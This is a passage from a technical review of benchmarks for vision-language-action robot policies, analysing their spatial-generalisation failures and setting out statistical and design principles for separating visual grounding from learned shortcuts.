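The averages combine tasks with very different results. Success on counting fell from 55–60% to zero for all three policies. Without that task, GR00T-N1.7 drops from 69% on familiar pairings to 53% on withheld ones, π0.5 from 71% to 49%, and MolmoAct2 from 76% to 62%. Counting therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the total decline.

In 148 of the 150 failed counting trials, the arm never started the task. The policy may have learned to treat the sight of two objects in the bowl as a sign to stop. Both withheld cases, going from two objects to one and from two to three, start with two objects in the bowl. If every counting demonstration moved a single object, no demonstration with a counting instruction started from that state, and two objects would have appeared in the bowl only at the end of an episode, when the arm had finished. This would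 be a scene shortcut like the one in the simulated burger task, where one remaining burger signalled that the first step was complete. Tien-Smith and colleagues don't test this explanation. The scene can't have stopped the arm by itself, because the arm often moved in the same scenes when it received a direct instruction.

In 75 of the 77 failures on object state, the policies took an object of the right kind in the wrong state, such as the upright white cup. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 34% of withheld trials and π0.5 in 36%. If each scene has two candidates, as in the white-cup example, random choice would succeed in 50%, just above the 95% confidence intervals for both policies. Scores below chance suggest that something learned in training led the policies to choose the wrong cup. Whenever a training instruction mentioned the state of a white cup, the correct cup was one that wasn't upside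 down. A policy that had learned which white cups are usually correct, and gave little weight to the word describing the cup's state, would make this mistake. MolmoAct2 mostly avoided it, succeeding in 76% of trials.

Scores for ordinal position barely decline on withheld pairings, but this doesn't show that the policies can use new combinations. The rows contain two to four objects, so a random choice would be right in 25% to 50% of trials, and the policies scored 35% to 50% on the pairings they had practised. They seem never to have learned the task well enough for withheld pairings to test whether they can use new combinations. In 74 of their 79 failures on withheld pairings, they chose the wrong object.

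Relational placement gives the most encouraging result. GR00T-N1.7 placed the pen correctly in 78% of withheld trials and π0.5 in 72%, slightly more than on familiar pairings. A correct placement was within three inches (7.6 cm) of the block and inside a 90-degree sector on the requested side. A policy that chose a side at random would be right about a quarter of the time. These two policies could therefore apply a direction word to a pair of objects that had never appeared with it. MolmoAct2, the best policy overall, fell from 80% to 50% on the same task, a difference between policies that a single average for "spatial understanding" would hide. It usually failed after approaching the correct object.

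Two other models succeeded too rarely on familiar pairings for a test on withheld pairings to be useful. A version of GR00T-N1.7 with all its parameters fine-tuned succeeded in 25 of 120 trials. VLA-0, which started from a general vision-language model and outputs movements as numbers in text, succeeded in none of 72. Models without robot pretraining can reach top scores on LIBERO, so the physical tasks were clearly harder. But neither comparison isolates a cause. For instance, the two versions of GR00T-N1.7 also had different learning rates, and only the frozen version was trained on data with the motionless opening frames removed.

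### Objects from other tasks

Tien-Smith and colleagues also tested familiar spatial concepts with objects that the policies had handled in a different task. Across five tasks, with 100 trials per condition, GR00T-N1.7 fell from 64% to 55%, π0.5 from 66% to 54%, and MolmoAct2 from 70% to 53%. The scenes differed in more than the object, so some of the drop may come from harder scenes.

Every training demonstration that moved the juggling ball ended with the ball in the bowl. When the instruction asked the robot to place the ball beside something else, none of the three policies put it in the bowl. They didn't always get the requested side right, but they had not learned the simplest shortcut, which would be to put the ball in the bowl whenever an instruction mentioned it.

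### When the right action is to do nothing

In another set of trials, the robot was supposed to stay still, either because the scene already met the goal or because no object fitted the description. The training data included no demonstrations of staying still. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, with 20 trials per cell. It ends with a control in which the robot did have to move.

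| Situation | GR00T-N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: number already correct | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Object state: no object in that state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinal position: no such place in the row | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference to another object: no candidate | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Relational placement: relation already correct | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| Relational placement: nearby, but on the wrong side | 5 | 15 | 5 |

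The last two rows show why the control was necessary. The policies stood still when the pen was close to the block, even on the wrong side, so without the control they would have seemed to recognise a finished task. As in the coffee task, it helps to add the two scores, because a policy that doesn't check the relation can't total more than 100% except by chance. The sums are 100% for GR00T-N1.7, 95% for π0.5 and 80% for MolmoAct2, so the scores are no evidence that the policies could tell the two situations apart. Tien-Smith and colleagues likewise attribute the high scores to a tendency to stay still when the objects are close together. The high counting scores are open to the same doubt, since the arm also did nothing in almost every withheld counting trial.

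The zeros are weaker evidence, as are the LIBERO trials with the salad dressing removed, because no demonstration showed how to respond to an impossible request. Acting anyway is undesirable, but it doesn't show that the policy would misread a request that makes sense.

### A lemon in the wrong place

A smaller experiment with the same type of arm does involve moved objects. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with a lemon, a mangosteen, two other objects and a fruit basket. The instruction was either to put the lemon in the basket or to put all the fruits in, and each instruction had 25 demonstrations in each of two layouts.

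When the researchers moved a target to a new place, the arm did not follow it and instead closed the gripper at a location learned in training, which they associate with the other objects from training. Even in the layouts used for training, the robot often succeeded only if the objects were exactly where they had been in the demonstrations. This is the clearest report of the LIBERO failure on a physical robot, but it only describes the failure and gives no number of trials, distances or success rate.

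The policy seems more brittle than π0.5 in simulation, where π0.5 still succeeded nine times out of ten after a 7 cm shift. That isn't very surprising with 25 demonstrations per combination. In the dataset, the lemon instruction also always came with a blue tablecloth and the instruction for all the fruits with a green one, so the policy could tell the tasks apart from the tablecloth alone.

The researchers then kept the fruit in places the arm had practised reaching and changed which fruits were present. When told to pack the lemon, the arm picked it up whenever it was on the table and stayed still whenever the lemon was already in the basket, whether the distractor was on the table, in the basket or absent. When there was no lemon, the arm took the distractor, froze or grasped at empty air. The researchers concede that this last case breaks the premise of the task. They also point out that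 a policy could pass the other cases with a simple rule, such as reaching for a certain colour.

The instruction to put all the fruits in the basket produced more informative results.

| | Mangosteen on table | Mangosteen in basket | Mangosteen absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon on table | Packs both (correct) | Packs the lemon and stops (correct) | Packs the lemon, then grasps at the mangosteen's usual place (failure) |
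| Lemon in basket | Often freezes (failure) | Stays still (correct) | Reaches out with no target or grasps at air (failure) |
| Lemon absent | Packs the mangosteen (correct) | Stays still (correct) | Grasps at air (not a fair test) |

Only the bottom-right cell breaks the premise, because it has no fruit. In the other eight, the instruction makes sense, and the policy behaved correctly in five. Including the six fair cells from the lemon instruction, the policy was correct in 11 of 14, so its three failures were specific rather than general.

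In the left-hand column, the arm packed the mangosteen when the lemon was absent, but often froze when the lemon was already in the basket. The remaining task and the arm's starting pose were the same in both cases. The researchers suggest that the arm barely moves because the policy gets conflicting cues, with the lemon in the basket indicating that the first step is over and the arm's resting pose matching the start of the task. The success without the lemon fits this explanation, since the visual sign of progress is gone. It doesn't prove the explanation, because a lemon in the basket at the start was also an unfamiliar image, which could itself have caused the freezing.

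The grasp at the missing mangosteen is easier to interpret. In training, the second grasp always followed the first, and the arm still made it when there was nothing to pick up. This shortcut relies on the order of actions more than on location, but it shows that the behaviour the researchers found in simulated fast-food packing can occur on a physical arm.

The experiment can't support the stronger conclusion that real-world failures come from a degraded internal representation and reflect a fundamental limit of current VLA models. It used one model, fine-tuned on one small dataset, and included no internal measurements during the physical trials. Each cell of the grid also gives a typical outcome without a count, so it isn't clear whether "freezes" was the outcome of every attempt or just the most common one.

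### Other tests with varied layouts

Other benchmarks vary layouts, but none repeats the position swap on a real table. *REALM* (2025) is mainly a simulation. Its eight pick-and-place tasks and two drawer tasks imitate episodes from DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, so that researchers can test policies without training them on simulated data. According to Tien-Smith and colleagues, physical experiments check the trends from the simulator. These experiments address the worry about unfamiliar images, but they check the simulator rather than separately test for spatial shortcuts.

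*RADAR* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five fine-tuned models on a physical Franka arm, with 32 trials per model under normal conditions. In eight of the 32, the robot had to understand relations between blocks in varied layouts. π0.5 succeeded in three of these eight trials, and the other models succeeded in none. π0 and π0-FAST each succeeded in two of four trials with a single block but in none of their other 28 trials. π0.5 therefore outperformed π0 on a physical robot as well, though the sample was very small.

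RADAR concludes that the models memorise links between pixels and movements, but this goes beyond its evidence because none of its conditions moves the target and keeps everything else the same. In a condition called "Background", π0.5 fell from 17 successes to none. The paper describes this condition as a change of scene layout in one place and as a change of tabletop texture or added objects in another, so we can't tell whether a change in position caused the failure.

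*ManipArena* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a task in which a two-armed robot puts items into a basket that stands on the left, in the centre or on the right. The paper compares two versions of π0.5 with DreamZero, a world-action model that generates video of what should happen next and derives its movements from it. Performance dropped depending on where the basket stood, by 44% and 57% for the two π0.5 versions and by 8% for DreamZero. On the task as a whole, the π0.5 versions scored 46.8 and 37 points out of 100, and DreamZero scored 97.8.

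DreamZero's result makes it unlikely that some basket positions were out of reach. The training data covered all three positions about equally, so the drop doesn't come from memorising one position that then changed. The π0.5 policies might have confused the three positions or handled one of them clumsily. Each policy had only ten trials spread over them, so a couple of bad trials could also explain much of the drop. DreamZero isn't a general solution, because it scored lower in total over the 15 tabletop tasks (500 points, against 626 and 641 for the two versions of π0.5) and took seven or eight seconds to compute each step on hardware where π0.5 took about a tenth of a second.

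## How can a test separate understanding from shortcuts?

The results of experiments on VLA models often fit two or three explanations, because several things changed at once, the robot had only a few trials, or the task had no right answer. A small hypothetical test with two cups shows what a test needs to distinguish between them.

### Two cups and two layouts

A red cup and a blue cup stand on a table, one at the top and one at the bottom. In every demonstration, the red cup is at the bottom. The test includes this layout and the reverse. In each layout, the instruction names "red" in half of the episodes and "blue" in the other half, and the arm always picks up one of the cups. The table lists the success rates (%) of five simple policies.

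| Policy | "red", trained layout | "blue", trained layout | "red", reversed layout | "blue", reversed layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves down for "red" and up for "blue" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always goes to the top | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always picks the red cup | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Locates the named cup | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

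Four of the five policies average 50%, although they behave very differently. Splitting the average by layout identifies the policy that ties words to motions, because its score falls from 100% in one layout to 0% in the other. A policy that always goes to the top and one that guesses both score 50% in each layout, so distinguishing them requires the separate scores for all four cells.

A real policy may follow a mixture of these rules. Let g be the share of episodes in which it locates the named cup and w the share in which it makes the motion tied to the word, with the other rules filling the rest. Every rule except locating the cup averages 50% over the four cells, so

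overall average = g + (1 − g) / 2, which gives g = 2 · (overall average) − 1.

Only the word-to-motion rule scores differently in the two layouts, so

w = (average in the trained layout) − (average in the reversed layout).

If a policy scores 100% in the trained layout and 40% in the reversed one, the formulas give g = 0.4 and w = 0.6. It follows the shortcut more often than it locates the cup, even though its average score is 70%.

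These formulas assume that the arm always picks up a cup. If it sometimes freezes, those episodes need to be counted separately, or freezing will look like a lack of visual grounding. The formulas also require all four cells. In the coffee task, the published scores for "red" and "blue" come only from the new arrangement. GR00T-N1.6's 5% is so far below chance that the missing scores hardly matter, but π0.5's 70% and 35% would be easier to interpret alongside its scores for the same words in the trained arrangement.

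### Other reasons for a low score

In a real experiment, a low score in the reversed layout could have several causes besides a shortcut. Each of the following rules removes one of them.

| Design rule | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Put each object in each place and ask for each object | The policy simply prefers one place or one object |
| Use only places and motions practised in training | The arm never learned the movement |
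| Repeat the scene with a direct instruction | The objects in this scene are too hard to reach or grasp |
| Record where the arm goes as well as success | The arm chose correctly but fumbled |
| Move objects by several distances | The policy copes with small shifts and fails only on large ones |
| Check that each episode is solvable and that the policy receives the right instruction | The test is faulty |
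| Change one input at a time | Some other change caused the failure |

Researchers can't always follow the first rule with existing tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a test that keeps a LIBERO scene fixed and swaps its instruction for one from another task. Each scene in the Goal suite allows nine swaps. Each scene in the Object suite allows five, presumably because not every grocery item is on the table. The Spatial suite allows none because all ten tasks have the same goal of putting the bowl on the plate. To test whether a policy follows instructions in the Spatial scenes, researchers have to write new tasks.

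The second and fifth rules can conflict. If the ketchup moves to a spot where no target ever stood, the arm needs a movement it may not have practised. Swapping the ketchup with another object can cause the same problem, because that object may never have been a target. LIBERO's Object suite has only two target places, so most swaps send the requested object to a spot where the arm never had to grasp anything in that suite. Two separate tests therefore make sense. One swaps objects between practised places to measure whether the model chooses the right object, and the other shifts objects by set distances to measure how far the skill extends.

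A direct instruction, like those in Spa-Bench, is a good control only if it refers to the same object as the instruction it is compared with and success is judged the same way. Otherwise, it may just be an easier task.

Recording where the arm goes matters because a policy can fail either at choosing the right object or at carrying out the movement. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) reports a gap between what VLA models perceive and how precisely they act. Emukpere and colleagues, who recorded reach as well as success, also recommend a series of tasks that gradually weakens the link between layout and target. BeTTER uses the distractor grasp rate, which is the share of grasp attempts that go to an invalid object. This rate leaves out episodes with no grasp attempt, so it separates wrong choices from failures to act. However, a policy that freezes in 19 episodes and grasps the right object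 in the 20th gets a perfect score of zero, so the number of attempts has to be reported with the rate.

The simplest way to check that an episode is solvable is to run a hand-written controller that receives the true positions from the simulator. If it completes the task from the same start state, the policy could have done so too. If it fails, the controller may be at fault, and a person should inspect the scene. To check the instruction, researchers can save the exact text that reaches the policy. In LIBERO-PRO, by Zhou and colleagues, the first check would have revealed that some objects start out of reach, and the second that the usual scripts can send the old instruction with the new goal.

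The wording of the test instructions also needs checking. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* first tested paraphrases on the Spatial suite by putting extra words in front of the original sentence. A policy that had memorised the sentence could still have found it there, so the paper replaced these prompts with hand-written paraphrases and repeated the test.

### Removing an input or scrambling it

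When a test changes one input at a time, the result can depend on what replaces that input. When Zhan and colleagues replaced all LIBERO instructions with a generic command such as "do something", π0 succeeded in 43.4% of Object episodes and 30.2% of Long ones. Fang and colleagues had measured 26.8% and 15.6% with an empty instruction. For π0.5, the two replacements gave nearly the same results on three suites, but on Spatial it scored 47.8% with the generic command and 68.2% with the empty instruction. The two groups' setups may account for part of these differences, but a test of how much a policy can do from the scene alone should still use several neutral instructions rather than one.

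Scrambling an input, as in the shuffle test with RageVLA, is often more informative than removing it, because the input keeps its usual form and only its content is wrong. If the success rate then drops sharply, the content must have mattered.

*Seeing What Execution Needs* (Jian and Xu, 2026) uses both kinds of control to test a narrower skill. Its benchmark includes a simulated coffee workstation with twelve camera views, and a system has to choose the views that show what the current command requires. For instance, placing a cup requires a view of the gap under the spout, while serving it requires a view of how full it is. A fixed, hand-written routine then carries out the command, and the simulator checks the result against conditions that the system never receives. The scene, views and routine stay the same while the command changes, so a poor result comes from the choice of views, not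 clumsy movement.

The rule-based reference system succeeded in 98.9% of the episodes that reuse an object for a different purpose. It succeeded in 19.7% when its choice of views was no longer linked to the command. A version that scored the views from their images also reached 98.9%. Shuffling those scores among the views cut its success to 11%, so this version evidently depended on what was in the images.

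Seven vision-language models that previewed all twelve views and chose three succeeded in only 26% to 43% of episodes. These results can't be compared fairly with the reference system's, because that system normally receives a description of what each view covers and works under a different protocol. The benchmark also can't measure how well a VLA model moves, because the routine controls all the movement.

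### What twenty trials can show

A well-designed test can still be too small. Many robot experiments have about 20 trials per condition, and a common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval,

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96.

| Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | 95% interval |
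|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 13 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 19 | 95% | 76% to 99% |

In 20 trials with two objects to choose from, either 1 or 19 successes would rule out guessing. Thirteen successes would be consistent with both guessing and a policy that chooses correctly four times out of five. Twenty trials are therefore enough to detect a policy that is nearly always wrong, but not to measure partial visual grounding. In the cup test, 20 trials in each of the four cells would leave a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points for both g and w.

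With LIBERO's usual 500 episodes per suite, a single score has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and 1.5 points when it is near 97%. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

Running two policies from the same start states can make a comparison more precise with much less work than adding episodes. Suppose policy A succeeds in 60 of 100 scenes and policy B in 50. If the two sets of scenes were unrelated, the 10-point difference would have a margin of about 14 points, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose both policies ran in the same 100 scenes. Both succeeded in 48, both failed in 38, only A succeeded in 12, and only B succeeded in 2. The scenes with equal outcomes don't show which policy is better. Of the other 14, A succeeded in 12, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 77 attempts.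 The margin on the difference falls to 7 points. This only works if researchers save the start states and publish the outcome of each episode, and many don't.

All these margins treat the episodes as independent, and episodes of one task usually aren't. After the position swap, π0.5 reached moved objects in 22% of Object episodes overall, but it reached the milk in none of 50. Once the first few milk episodes have failed, the rest add very little. A standard correction for this gives the effective number of episodes as

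n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the number of episodes per task and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 500 episodes over ten tasks and a modest ρ of 0.1, the effective number is 85 and the margin grows from 4.4 to about 11 points. The same 500 episodes spread over 100 tasks would count as 357, with a margin of about 5 points.

The 4.4-point margin applies to claims about how the policy would do on more start states of the same ten tasks. A claim about layout shifts in general must use the larger margin, because a suite that swaps objects once per task contains only ten new layouts, no matter how often the robot repeats them.

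Jian and Xu deal with this by resampling whole groups of related scenes. Their main test has 250 groups with two variants in each. To compare two methods, their paired scene-group bootstrap draws groups at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the methods, and repeats this many times to get an interval for that difference. They report 60,000 episodes for one part of the benchmark, but these come from running many methods and settings on the same 500 cases, so the number of scenes is a better guide to the sample size.

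### BeTTER and its sixty variations

BeTTER comes closest to the test with the cups. According to *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, BeTTER's developers started from seven templates, such as loose packing or precision insertion. A vision-language model filled in a template with a scenario, an instruction and a list of objects with plausible sizes and weights. Software found matching 3D models in large online collections, and a person adjusted those that had to fit exactly, such as a plate in a dish rack. This produced ten base tasks.

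The developers then expanded these base tasks to 60 variations by moving objects, recombining familiar steps, substituting lookalikes or lengthening the task. People record a few demonstrations for each base task, and software adapts them to other layouts and objects. During each episode, the simulator logs depth maps, object outlines and the exact position of every object. Researchers can use these logs to work out which object the gripper approached and when, which gives them more information about a failed episode than a score of zero.

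The tests are well designed, but their outcomes are mostly unknown. The published results cover only four of the ten base tasks, and the paper gives no trial counts. The developers say they prefer an overview of the tasks to exhaustive scores for every variation.

### Rising difficulty in LIBERO-X

*LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data as well as the test. Human operators recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene has six tasks on average, so a model can rarely infer the task from the scene alone. The test has five levels, and each keeps the changes from the levels before it. The table shows success rates in per cent for five models that the researchers fine-tuned on these demonstrations.

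| Level | What it adds | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.5 | π0 | X-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2 | 43.3 | 29.4 | 30.1 | 29.0 |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2 | 32.9 | 21.9 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| 3 | Exchanged places and extra objects | 36.0 | 18.7 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 24.1 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

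The largest average drop, 12.7 points, comes at level 3. This fits the evidence that swapping objects is harder for these models to handle than shifting them, but level 3 also adds irrelevant objects, and the design can't separate the two effects. The researchers don't give the shifts at levels 1 and 2 in centimetres, so the scores can't be plotted against distance.

Because the changes accumulate, the later ones also look milder than they are. The average drop at level 5 is only 3.3 points, which Wang and colleagues call modest, but few successes were left to lose by then. π0.5 lost a quarter of its remaining successes to rewording, a larger share than it lost to the larger shifts at level 2. On ordinary LIBERO scenes, however, π0.5 scored 96% with paraphrases in the unofficial rerun of LIBERO-PRO. Rewording may therefore do harm mainly when the scene is also unfamiliar, or the difference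 may come from the training data. Testing the paraphrases in the level 1 scenes would help distinguish these explanations.

The scores at level 1 are surprising, since LIBERO also has only small shifts and π0.5 scores about 97% there. Wang and colleagues think the contrast shows that LIBERO hides the models' limitations. The time limit explains part of the contrast. They stop each episode after 1.1 times the average human completion time, to prevent success through repeated attempts. Their appendix gives π0.5's scores on single-action tasks under other time limits, in per cent.

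| Level | 1.0 × human time | 1.1 × | 1.5 × | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 70.9 | 85.9 | 89.9 |
| 2 | 42.9 | 59.8 | 75.6 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 30.9 | 42.4 | 57.7 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 21.2 | 28.5 | 37.4 | 46.5 |

On these tasks, nearly two thirds of the failures at level 1 disappear without a time limit, so in those cases the policy was just too slow. The training data probably matters as well, because LIBERO-X has about four demonstrations per task and LIBERO has 50. But the time limit has little effect on the drop between levels 1 and 3, which is 28.5 points with the standard limit and 26.2 points without one. The effect of the new layouts is therefore real.

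Wang and colleagues suggest that the failures that remain under generous limits come from errors of perception or logic. They could have checked this by recording where the arm went, but they didn't. Some of their instructions identify an object by distance, such as "the nearest plate relative to the robot". On these tasks, without a time limit, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of episodes at level 1, 34% at level 2 and 1% at level 3. GR00T-N1.5, the weaker model overall, succeeded in 22% at level 3, so the tasks weren't all impossible. π0.5's fall to nearly zero when objects change places strongly hints at memorised locations, which would produce the same pattern as in the top row of the cup table. However, the percentages are all whole numbers, which would fit 100 episodes, or just ten tasks, so a few awkward scenes could also have a large influence.

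### Separate or combined changes

LIBERO-Gen sorts its tests by how they relate to the training data. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes three tiers: situations from the same range as training, new combinations, and a new domain. π0.5 did best of the models tested, scoring 64.0% on spatial recombination and 21.2% on task recombination. An overall average would have hidden this 43-point gap.

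The gap suggests that π0.5 handles familiar things in new places better than familiar parts of tasks in new combinations. Results on BeTTER's fast-food task suggest something similar, since the policies rarely managed to pack the fries and then the drink. But the two LIBERO-Gen scores are comparable only if the two sets of tasks are about equally hard to carry out. Each score would need to be accompanied by a score for the same movements in familiar combinations.

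Other recent benchmarks also test each kind of change separately. *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics* (2026) introduces MESA, which has separate suites for familiar conditions, new spatial configurations, new instances of familiar object types, new object types, and new combinations of subtasks. *VLA-Arena* (2026) grades difficulty separately for task structure, command wording, and images.

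Testing each change separately makes it easier to tell which one caused a drop in performance, while the cumulative levels of LIBERO-X are closer to a real kitchen, where the cup has moved, the light is different and the request is worded in a new way. A test can combine some of both advantages by crossing two changes, such as layout and wording, to give four conditions: neither change, each one alone, and both. If moving the objects lowers the score by 20 points, rewording the request lowers it by 5, and doing both lowers it by 50, then half of the 50-point loss comes from the combination. Measuring this requires all four conditions, which neither separate suites nor cumulative levels include.

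### Training for the test

Once a test is public, developers can train for it. If the demonstrations for the two cups included both layouts, a policy could memorise four entries, one for each pairing of word and layout, and score 100% in every cell. Adding more possible places for the cups makes memorising harder. With k places, two cups can be arranged in k(k − 1) ways, and each layout has two possible instructions, so two places require 4 entries and ten require 180. Developers can also withhold some layouts from training, so that memorising every training case does not provide the answers for those layouts.

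Training on varied layouts is fine, but it changes what the score means. The layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, the suite by Fei and colleagues, tested extrapolation for policies trained on LIBERO's own demonstrations, but they only test a policy trained on the same kinds of change under conditions similar to its training data.

Success on one altered benchmark may also not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues used LIBERO-X to test a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on more than 20,000 LIBERO-Plus demonstrations. It succeeded in 0.9% of episodes at level 1, compared with 29.0% for the version trained on the 2,520 LIBERO-X demonstrations. They conclude that diversity of movement matters more than quantity of data, but the comparison can't establish this because only the second version was trained on the kinds of task in the test. The result does show that training on thousands of altered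 scenes didn't produce a policy that could handle different tasks in the same simulator.

π0.5 shows a similar contrast. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists its total on LIBERO-Plus as 84.6%, well above its score at any level of LIBERO-X. The training data, the tasks and the time limits all differ, so the two numbers say little about which kind of change is harder. They are a good reason not to call a policy "robust" without naming the test.

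Software that generates new tasks, like that in BeTTER and MESA, can help separate understanding from shortcuts. An independent group could use it to create the test layouts after training ends and keep them private until the results are in. But developers can use the same generator to produce training data, so the test should also include objects or arrangements that the generator doesn't normally produce.

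### What a pass leaves open

Simulation can supply the hundreds of layouts needed for the statistics, but it omits much of what varies on a real table, such as a bumped camera, a slippery cup or worn gripper pads. Tests on a physical robot include this variation, but every trial takes a person's time. A reasonable approach is to establish the pattern across cells in simulation, then repeat a few cells on a physical robot. Those should be cells where the competing explanations predict very different results, such as 0% and 100%, because 20 trials are enough to distinguish them.

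Even a perfect score doesn't show how the policy works. A policy could look only at the top place, moving the arm up if the cup there has the colour in the instruction and down otherwise. It would score 100% in all four cells but fail once a third place was used. Adding the third place to the test would exclude this shortcut, but no finite set of layouts can exclude every shortcut.

How much the distinction between understanding and shortcuts matters depends on the claim. A warehouse that needs to know whether the robot picks the right cup from ten shelf positions can test those ten positions, and how the model works inside makes little difference. A claim that the model represents where the cup is needs evidence from inside the model. A failed reach doesn't settle that claim either, since π0.5's attention could land on a moved bottle while the arm went to the old place. Behavioral and internal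 evidence would be stronger together. Researchers could run all four cells of the cup test with π0.5's image route blocked, and again with its direct route blocked. If the correct choices in the reversed layout disappeared only when the image route was blocked, those choices would depend on information that passes through the image.
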